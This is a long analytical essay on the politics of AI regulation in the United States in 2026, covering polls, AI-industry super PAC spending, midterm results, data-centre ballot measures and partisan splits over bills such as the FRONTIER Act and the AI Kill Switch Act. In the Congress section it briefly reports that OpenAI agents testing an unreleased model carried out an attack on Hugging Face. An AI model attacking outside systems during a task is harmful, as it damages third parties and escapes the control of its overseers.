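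About two thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in both the AP-NORC and ABC polls, yet only about a quarter trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans. The Democrats had no agreed AI policy at the time, so voters could hardly give them credit for one. Respondents to a Fox News poll were also divided over who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

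Polls on AI can also overstate how much the issue matters to people when they vote. In May 2026, 77 per cent of voters told Fox that federal action on AI rules was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The question covered AI alone, and people will readily call several problems urgent when asked about them one at a time. When Navigator Research had people compare AI with other issues, few made it a priority. Exit polls such as NBC's are a better way to measure AI's effect on voting, because they question people who have just voted.

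## What did money and votes show in the 2026 midterm elections?

In NBC's exit poll for the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Democrats won both houses. The main super PAC network opposed to strict AI rules lost the few close races it entered, and campaigners for regulation claimed a mandate. But people in the AI industry had funded much of the spending on both sides, and very few candidates had raised superintelligence with voters.

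### Who paid for the super PACs?

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, started in August 2025. Its main committee reported raising about $75 million, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks political money from the technology industry. Almost all of that came from four people. Gage lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and a combined $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

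The main committee passes money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The same donors can therefore advertise in both parties' primaries under different names. A third committee, Building the Future, supports data centres and began running advertisements in mid-October. The network also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

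The network's claims about its size are hard to check. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that, by April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but Citation Needed found only $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings. Some of the difference may have gone to the non-profit, and some may have been pledged but not yet received. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

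Public First, the rival network, began a few months later. Its founders, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, are former members of Congress, one from each party, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). They want more disclosure from frontier developers, tighter controls on chip exports, and no federal override of state AI laws. They have one committee for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values.

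Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind those committees, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. The non-profit can still use that money for its other work and save other donors' money for elections, which weakens the condition. It does not have to name those donors.

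Two smaller groups campaign against politicians who benefit from AI industry money. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions, and a leader of Tomorrow Together worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

The two main networks disagree mostly about whether Congress should override state laws and how strict any federal rules should be. Neither calls for a ban on superintelligence. A win for a Public First candidate is therefore some evidence that voters support guardrails, but almost no evidence that they support a ban.

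### A model from the cryptocurrency industry

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In the 2024 elections, Fairshake used a very large fund to attack a few candidates who wanted strict rules and to support candidates friendly to the industry in both parties. Politicians who saw a colleague lose could decide that regulating cryptocurrency was not worth the risk. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, used to be Fairshake's spokesman.

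According to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website, Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the value of a currency, and advanced a second bill that large cryptocurrency companies favoured. Spending by the super PAC Fairshake may have helped, but Trump also supported the industry, so the results can't be credited to the super PAC alone.

The strategy works best when few voters care about the subject. In 2024, a candidate could accept Fairshake's help with little fear that voters would mind. By 2026, most people had an opinion about AI, and an opponent could turn the industry's support into an attack. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) still predicts that AI companies will get the policies they paid for, as older industries have. The center wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending,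 so it has a reason to stress how well such spending works.

### How much did each side spend?

The published totals look contradictory mainly because they cover different committees, races and dates.

| Count | Leading the Future or its side | Public First or its side | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $50.7 million for both networks together | (included) | Primaries only |
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Federal races to 6 November, including allied committees |
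| Citation Needed | $37.3 million | $23.3 million | Independent expenditures by each network |
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | The midterms as a whole; the second figure is Public First's own |

An independent expenditure is money that a committee spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. It does not include staff, gifts to other committees, or advertisements that discuss an issue without supporting or opposing a candidate. Federal filings also leave out most spending on state elections. The larger figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* probably include some of this spending. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Florida's race for governor, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Scott Wiener.

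The first and third counts are broadly consistent. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million in the primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves $23.3 million for Public First, the same as Citation Needed's figure. Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, bringing its total to about $34.8 million. Late spending could account for the rest of Citation Needed's $37.3 million.

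The $27.9 million in Gage's guide is harder to explain, because it is barely more than Leading the Future spent in the primaries alone. Transformer's *About This Tracker* states that the tracker follows a selected list of committees, so it may have missed some. According to the guide, the tracker recorded $3.2 million in support of one Senate candidate, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. A better estimate of Leading the Future's direct spending on federal candidates is between $35 million and $40 million.

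On that estimate, Leading the Future spent more on federal candidates than Public First did, but the committees that favoured regulation may together have spent slightly more than the industry's side. These totals may change because they predate the reports that committees had to file by 3 December.

The AI networks were small compared with MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, which spent $471 million in 2026 (MAGA Inc., 2026, *FEC Form 3X*). Brockman gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in the second half of 2025 (Singh, 2026, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*). He and his wife gave the same amount to Leading the Future. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to politics during the election cycle (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), and less than half of that went to the AI network. Donors like these also care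 about taxes and cryptocurrency, so their gifts to Trump's allies are weak evidence of what they want on AI.

### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state assembly member, had written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a wealthy Manhattan district where the Democratic primary would probably decide the seat. Think Big began advertising there in December 2025, six months before the primary. One early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", WYSU (2026) reported.

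Public First defended Bores. The two networks spent $21.3 million on him, about $8.2 million opposing him and $13.2 million supporting him. On 23 June he lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, who had 39.1 per cent to Bores's 35 with 85 per cent of the vote counted.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but several other factors could have caused his defeat. The retiring congressman, the governor and former mayor Michael Bloomberg all endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, more than the AI network spent against Bores.

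Bores said the attacks "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and many observers thought they had helped him by letting him run as the industry's enemy. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* offers a little evidence for this. It reported a March poll that put Bores on 20 per cent and Lasher on 19, after Leading the Future's first $1.95 million of attacks. Bores gained 15 points by June, so the advertisements did not make his support collapse. But Lasher gained 20, and the poll came from Public First's own non-profit. Nobody can tell from these numbers how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

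The attack was also meant to warn other politicians, and for that purpose his defeat mattered less than the amount spent against him. A state legislator considering a similar law now knows that the industry may spend $8 million to stop her, but also that someone else may spend $13 million to defend her. If she doubts that Public First would defend her, she may still decide not to propose the law.

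The race had a clearer effect on the network's donors. Afterward, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's political spending, and he dropped plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### Safe seats and close races

The two networks spent much less directly on candidates after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, though Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. A researcher at Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. Leading the Future said that money has more effect in primaries, when many voters don't yet know the candidates. Both explanations could be true, but Leading the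 Future's doesn't explain why most of its general-election money went to safe seats.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, they also gained six governorships, giving them 30 and their first majority since 2011. AI or data centres came up in several prominent races.

| Race | How AI came into it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown's side attacked Jon Husted's vote for data-centre tax breaks | Brown, Democrat |
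| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building data centres | Hinojosa, Democrat |
| Georgia, governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned partly on a moratorium | Bottoms, Democrat |
| South Carolina, Senate | Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" | Andrews, Democrat |
| Colorado's 8th district | Manny Rutinel campaigned on his record of AI legislation | Rutinel, Democrat |
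| Florida's 25th district | Leading the Future had supported Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported Scott Singer | Moskowitz, Democrat |

Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where the network's committees spent $4.8 million to keep Senator Darline Graham in office. She lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The network also lost its other two competitive general-election races, in Montana and North Carolina.

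Even so, 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races undecided, when NDTV Profit published the count. In the same count, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates had won. The difference mostly reflects which candidates they chose. In Texas, for instance, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, who easily won his Republican primary outright, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Supporting a likely winner can still be useful if he is grateful for the help, but it does not guarantee his agreement. For example, Byron Donalds of Florida accepted the network's help in his race for governor and then supported state AI rules.

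Public First's results show how much party mattered. Gage found that Public First's Democratic candidates won and its Republican candidates mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the AI industry beat Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. If voters had mainly wanted the candidate who was tougher on AI companies, Singer should have had an advantage.

Gage counts eleven defeats among the targets of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, but warns that the effect of their money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Both groups opposed Husted, so they targeted ten different candidates, nine of them Republicans. If the wave alone gave each of those nine a 90 per cent chance of losing, and their results were independent, all nine would lose about 39 per cent of the time without the groups' spending. The true chance would be higher, because a national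 wave makes candidates of the same party lose together.

The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, so a national swing against Republicans can't explain his loss. Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 to support his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. His loss is the best example of AI money possibly hurting a politician, though voters may have wanted a new representative for other reasons.

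### Did 40 of 41 data-centre measures pass, or 33 of 45?

Local voters also decided dozens of measures on data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives two counts. The election site Ballotpedia and the broadcaster CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, of which 40 went against the industry. The news service Stateline reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading, and that about a dozen more were uncounted.

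Stateline published its count of 33 victories late on election night, when the other 12 measures had not failed. The sources may also disagree about which measures belong on the list. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* includes a Kansas restriction on a type of battery storage among the 41. Either way, opponents of data centres won nearly everywhere officials had finished counting.

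The 41 measures ranged from permanent bans to advisory votes. Some towns imposed a moratorium, while others limited energy use or required a public vote before construction. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

These results are strong evidence about the places that voted but weaker evidence about the country, because local measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project. Even 40 victories may do little to slow the training of frontier models, since developers can build elsewhere.

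### What the exit poll can show

In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of respondents called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and 33 per cent called them a major factor, for a total of 56 per cent. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result cannot separate people worried about electricity bills from people worried about human extinction. Some news reports made the result look narrower than it was. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the 56 per cent figure as being about data centres alone.

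AI can also be a major factor for voters without changing their votes. A lifelong Democrat may sincerely say that AI mattered to her, even though she would never have voted Republican. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in the network's exit poll that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This suggests that party loyalty often outweighed the issue, even among people who disagreed with Trump about it.

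Voters ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy above AI, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, and the war with Iran also hurt Republicans. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, part of an asset manager, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. That is hard to believe, because voters had so many other reasons to be angry with the president's party.

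Still, Republicans probably lost some votes over AI. The Talking Points Memo article reported an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents leaned Democratic even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had turned against Trump for another reason might also have turned against the data centres he praised, which would produce the same pattern without data centres changing anyone's vote.

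### Did voters reject superintelligence?

Greg Casar, who has a bill to ban superintelligence, called the election results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right, but Americans did not vote on his bill, and most of the candidates who made AI prominent talked about data centres, tax breaks or the power of technology companies. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won his Senate race decisively, came closer to the subject in his victory speech, when he said that technology leaders build bunkers while warning that their AI could cause human extinction. He said this after voting had ended, so it could not have affected the result.

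Asked in the August survey to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale. Of these answers, this distrust comes closest to an objection to superintelligence, but it could also apply to today's chatbots.

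Mike Rogers, the Republican who said after Amodei's essay that AI development had to slow down, lost his Senate race in Michigan. A conservative group that supports the AI industry had spent about $1 million to help him despite his statement. His loss may suggest that slowing AI was not voters' main concern, though he might have lost by more without the statement. It does not show that voters opposed a slowdown, because it was a very bad year for Republicans.

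### What comparison would show an effect?

To find out whether the AI issue reduced a Republican's vote, researchers would have to estimate how she would have done if nobody had raised it. They could compare Republicans targeted over AI with others matched for previous result, incumbency, local income and campaign spending, and measure how far each group's vote share fell from the party's 2024 result.

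Suppose Republicans who were attacked over AI did 12 points worse on average than in 2024, and similar Republicans who weren't did 10 points worse. The attacks would account for about two points, and the other ten would reflect whatever hurt the whole party. Even those two points might be chance. If similar districts typically differ by four points for unrelated reasons, an average of nine races has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

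Matching has another weakness, because campaign groups choose targets they already expect to beat. Television broadcasting areas offer a partial solution. They sometimes divide a congressional district, so neighbours with the same candidates may see different advertisements. If voters on the side with more AI advertising moved further towards the Democrat than those just across the boundary, the advertising would be a more likely cause than the national mood.

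Researchers could study data centres separately by comparing towns where a developer announced a project with towns it shortlisted but rejected. The two groups should be alike in most respects, since the same company considered both suitable. A larger swing against Republicans in the chosen towns would suggest that data centres affected how people voted.

For superintelligence, the comparison would need candidates who publicly disagreed about whether anyone should build it. Party primaries would be the best place to look because the candidates share a party, so a national swing toward one party can't favour any of them over the others. The Bores primary doesn't qualify, since the law that made him a target lets companies build whatever they like as long as they publish a safety plan and report serious incidents.

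## How far does Congress split by party, and what explains it?

Members of Congress seem to divide over AI by party more sharply than their voters do, at least on whether AI is broadly good. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, tried to classify every senator and representative as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. She found enough public statements and bills to classify 256 of them. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans she classified were positive, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 per cent took the opposite view.

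### What the survey measured

Mathur usually counted members as critical if they had made sceptical remarks about AI or sponsored a bill for more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve states' power to regulate AI. She usually counted them as positive if they wanted less regulation so that AI could advance. Senator Mike Lee of Utah, for example, had argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure.

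These categories mix several disputes, none of them specifically about superintelligence. Even Bernie Sanders has said that AI isn't inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it.

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". To check her judgements she emailed every member, and ten gave interviews while 38 others sent statements. (The party totals she published, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255, but one missing member hardly matters.)

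Many Democrats objected to being called "critical" of AI. Their press staff told Mathur that the word was too simple for someone who wanted both innovation and protection, and she moved a dozen of them to "mixed". Dave Min of California, who had warned at a meeting that AI's effects might lead to "a revolution on our hands", replied to Mathur that AI was "unleashing tremendous innovation" but also created challenges. Only one Republican office asked for a change, requesting that its member be listed as very positive rather than mixed.

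Without those dozen changes, about 68 per cent of the classified Democrats would have been critical, so the parties would have looked almost equally united. Some Democrats may have wanted to avoid annoying donors. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending "obviously affects members". Others worry about China or really do have mixed views. Min's second statement is compatible with the first, just more polite.

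The survey also leaves out about 280 members who had said too little to classify. If all of them were mixed, only about three in ten Republicans in Congress would be positive and three in ten Democrats critical. That is an extreme assumption, but members who speak about AI probably have stronger views than those who don't.

### Bills with sponsors from both parties

The broadest bipartisan bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits.

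The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Few people would expect a bill with a Republican sponsor to include this power, which would allow the government to halt one dangerous project without pausing the whole industry.

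The bill has run into trouble over preemption because, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, which brings it closer to the dispute over superintelligence. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A Democratic House could pass her version, but it would need Republican votes in the Senate.

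Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to do so in an emergency. A company that defied such an order could owe $20 million a day. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before January.

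The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, using an unreleased model.

Two Senate Republicans, Ted Cruz and party leader John Thune, have negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their most advanced models to prevent such disasters. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and to override some state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing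 catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test products.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 11 September negotiators were disagreeing about how far to go. At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). After the election, Cruz said he still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

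A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). By mid-September the bill did not have enough support to reach the floor.

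In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system goes wrong, though it cannot send a bill to the floor. One of its three co-chairs, Moran, is a Republican, although WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* says three Democrats launched it. Moran's involvement in both the caucus and the Kill Switch Act shows that a Republican from a conservative state can work on the risk of losing control of AI without calling for slower development.

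### The split depends on the question

The table shows what is known about each party's support for different policies in Congress. Only two of its rows rest on recorded votes.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude to AI | Nearly 60% critical | Nearly 70% positive | The views of about 280 members |
| Faster permits for data centres and energy projects | 46 in the House and 14 in the Senate voted yes | 202 in the House and most in the Senate voted yes | How many cared mainly about data centres |
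| Blocking state AI laws without a federal standard | All senators opposed in 2025 | All senators but one opposed in 2025 | How Republicans would vote if the result were close |
| Blocking state laws as part of a federal standard | Divided | Leaders mostly in favour | Numbers in both parties |
| Guardrails for frontier models | Leaders in favour | Some sponsors and negotiators | Numbers in both parties |
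| A pause on frontier development | Few open supporters | Leaders opposed | Most members' views |
| A ban on superintelligence | Greg Casar, with Sanders, an independent | No named sponsor | Most members' views |

In the most recent vote, on 1 December, the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 to 176. The bill speeds up permits for projects on federal land, including data centres and renewable energy, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). Most Democrats voted against it, often because it weakens environmental reviews and Native American tribes' say over projects. The vote therefore reflects a familiar split over energy and land at least as much as one over AI.

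Some leading Republicans and Democrats sound alike on frontier development. At an event on 8 October, Democrat Ted Lieu and Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act, both rejected a slowdown and supported kill switches, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. NOTUS would probably put many members who agree with Guthrie in different categories from many who agree with Lieu, but both men prefer guardrails to a pause.

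Support for a pause or something close to it is growing mainly among Democrats. Ro Khanna told CNBC in September that he planned a bill to ban self-improving models until federal guardrails were in place, according to Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, called during his campaign for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Associated Press reported in December that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI down, but did not name them. I expect that nearly every Republican and a large share of Democrats would oppose the Sanders bill if Congress voted on it now.

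### What could explain the divide?

At least four explanations are plausible. They lead to different predictions about when the parties would have split and which members would break with their party.

| Explanation | When the split should appear | Who should dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans follow Trump | After he takes a position | Those who do not need his support |
| The industry rewards its allies | After its money and leaders move towards one party | Members who depend on its donors, in either party |
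| The parties have long disagreed about regulation | As soon as anyone proposes binding rules | Members who already break with their party on business |
| One party sees votes in the issue | After polls show an advantage | Members whose own voters differ from the party's |

Trump's influence fits the timing well. Lindsey Graham and other Republicans could support licensing in 2023, before Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a California Republican, called the president the strongest voice on why America must lead in AI.

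The dissenters also partly fit this explanation. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who disputed Trump's claim that the danger was a "hoax", was retiring. Thune, Cruz and Hawley did not face election in 2026. Neither did John Kennedy, whose own kill-switch bill the Senate blocked in September. Moran and Obernolte were up for election, but they introduced their bills after their states' primaries, when Trump could no longer hurt them by endorsing a rival Republican. But the attack on Hugging Face became public just before they acted, and could explain the timing equally well.

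The case of Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, is a small test of whether dissenting from the White House on AI hurts a Republican's career. In February the White House opposed his bill on frontier developers, and the bill died. Four months later he challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back. The White House was able to stop the bill without ending his career, but it had not campaigned against him, and many primary voters may never have heard about its letter objecting to the bill.

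Industry money explains less of the split. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, so its spending should make both friendlier to AI companies. It also started in August 2025, a year after the Republican platform attacked Biden's order. Fear of that spending better explains why some Democrats asked NOTUS for a gentler label than why the parties split.

Trump's alliance with technology investors is a more plausible explanation, but it is hard to separate from his own influence. Musk and Andreessen endorsed him in July 2024, the same month Republicans adopted their platform. If Trump took his position partly from them, both explanations are true, because the investors influenced Congress through him. Khanna's position is hard to explain by local industry, since he represents part of Silicon Valley but plans one of the strictest bills.

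Many Republicans' statements about AI fit long-standing Republican views of regulation. Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that "the less government is involved in this, the better", a view that could apply to almost any industry. According to a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that the split reflects the parties' historical positions on technology, with Democrats emphasising consumer protection and concerns about concentrated corporate power.

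These views alone do not explain the timing, because Republicans also disliked regulation in 2023, though the views could have stayed hidden until members had to vote. They also do not explain why Republican leaders want to override state AI laws, since the party has usually defended states' powers. They better explain the form cooperation takes. Republicans have often accepted strong government powers over weapons and national security, and Cruz describes the Senate bill as addressing biological and nuclear threats, so Democrats seeking Republican votes might do better to talk about bioweapons than about oligarchs.

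Electoral advantage cannot easily explain how the split began. In an NBC poll from late February and early March 2026, 20 per cent of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19 per cent preferred Democrats and 33 per cent thought neither would do well, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Neither party had much to gain, yet by June NOTUS found the two far apart. Most Republican voters wanted more regulation, so if members had been following voters, more Republicans in Congress should have supported it. Electoral incentives could explain why Mike Rogers said he wanted to slow AI while running in a swing state, but there were few dissenters like him.

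Winning over voters may matter more from now on. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told Democratic leaders that they had "a two-year audition" before the next presidential election, with AI safety as one of three priorities. But some incoming House committee chairs are lobbying against a select committee on AI, so a party can struggle to act on the issue even when it thinks doing so would win votes.

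Most likely, the parties' long-standing views of regulation made a split possible, and Trump and his allies in the industry turned it into a party position in 2024 and 2025. If Trump endorsed mandatory audits and most Republicans in Congress accepted them within weeks, that would be good evidence that they follow him. If they resisted, that would suggest their own views or their donors matter more than I have claimed.

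### Do voters follow their leaders?

Political scientists have good evidence that cues from political elites change voters' views. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people, chosen at random, that Trump supported a liberal policy, and told others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans on average moved towards whichever position they heard he held.

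Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated interviews with the same people and found that voters often chose a politician first and adopted the politician's policies later. Pew's yearly figures on AI can't show this as clearly, because some worried Republicans may have stopped calling themselves Republicans rather than changed their minds about AI.

Both studies are about voters. Members of Congress usually know much more about a bill than voters do, and they have other reasons to follow a president. He can endorse their opponents or veto bills they have worked on. Trump said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, so a Republican who privately likes the FRONTIER Act may see little reason to fight for it.

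### Climate change

Climate change is a warning for people who want to keep AI out of party politics. In 1998, just under half of Republicans and about the same share of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the share had risen to about three quarters among Democrats and fallen to about two fifths among Republicans.

Members of Congress divided by party on the environment before voters did. Charles Shipan and William Lowry, in *Environmental Policy and Party Divergence in Congress* (2001), traced a growing gap between the parties' environmental votes back to the 1970s. Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap (2014) found that supporters of the two parties began to move apart on environmental spending only in the early 1990s. That order is consistent with voters following their leaders, though other changes over those decades, such as conservatives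 leaving the Democratic Party, could have contributed.

Voters can also react against the other side's leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters became more sceptical about climate change partly because they kept hearing Democrats talk about it. If the same happened with AI, Barack Obama's request for a very public conversation could make Republican voters less willing to support a pause. But this kind of reaction can't explain the fall in Republicans' concern about AI so far, because most of it came between 2023 and 2025, before leading Democrats said much about the subject.

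Trump has called both climate change and the danger from AI a hoax, but the two cases differ in ways that could keep voters closer together on AI. Oil and coal companies mostly fought limits on emissions, whereas the heads of several AI companies have asked for some kind of restraint. Nobody can yet measure superintelligence the way scientists could measure rising temperatures. That makes the danger easier to dismiss, but it also means that one incident can change people's minds quickly. Republican voters came to agree with leaders who opposed climate regulation, but most of them still want more regulation of AI than their leaders do.

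### The nuclear freeze

The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the early 1980s is a more hopeful comparison for people who want to halt AI. Polls usually found that about 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, including many Republicans, even though Reagan opposed it. In November 1982, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot. So a popular president's opposition does not always turn his party's voters against an idea, at least within a few years.

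Congress was more divided along party lines, but not completely. Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced the nuclear freeze resolution in the Senate. The House rejected a freeze by two votes in August 1982, then passed a version the following May by 278 to 149. Sixty Republicans, more than a third of the party's House members, voted for it. The Senate rejected it that autumn.

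The nuclear freeze resolution was not binding, so a Republican could vote for it and then support new missiles, as some House members did. The Sanders bill would impose a mandatory pause with prison penalties, which makes it much harder to support as a gesture. Polls found that support for the freeze fell sharply if the Soviet Union might cheat or end up stronger. Support for slowing AI similarly falls when pollsters mention losing the lead to China.

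Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that pressure from the freeze movement helped bring Reagan's administration into arms talks. If he is right, a campaign can influence a hostile president without getting a law through Congress. But Reagan could negotiate over weapons his own government owned, whereas Trump would have to persuade or compel private companies to stop, and some of their heads are his allies. The freeze campaign also had a Republican, Hatfield, to put its demand to the Senate, while no Republican has yet put their name to a ban on superintelligence.

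## Do parties in other countries divide over superintelligence?

In Britain, a Conservative former AI minister and a former Labour shadow chancellor from the left of his party have signed the same warning about superintelligence. ControlAI, a London campaign group, has been collecting such signatures since December 2024. Its *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not mention a ban.

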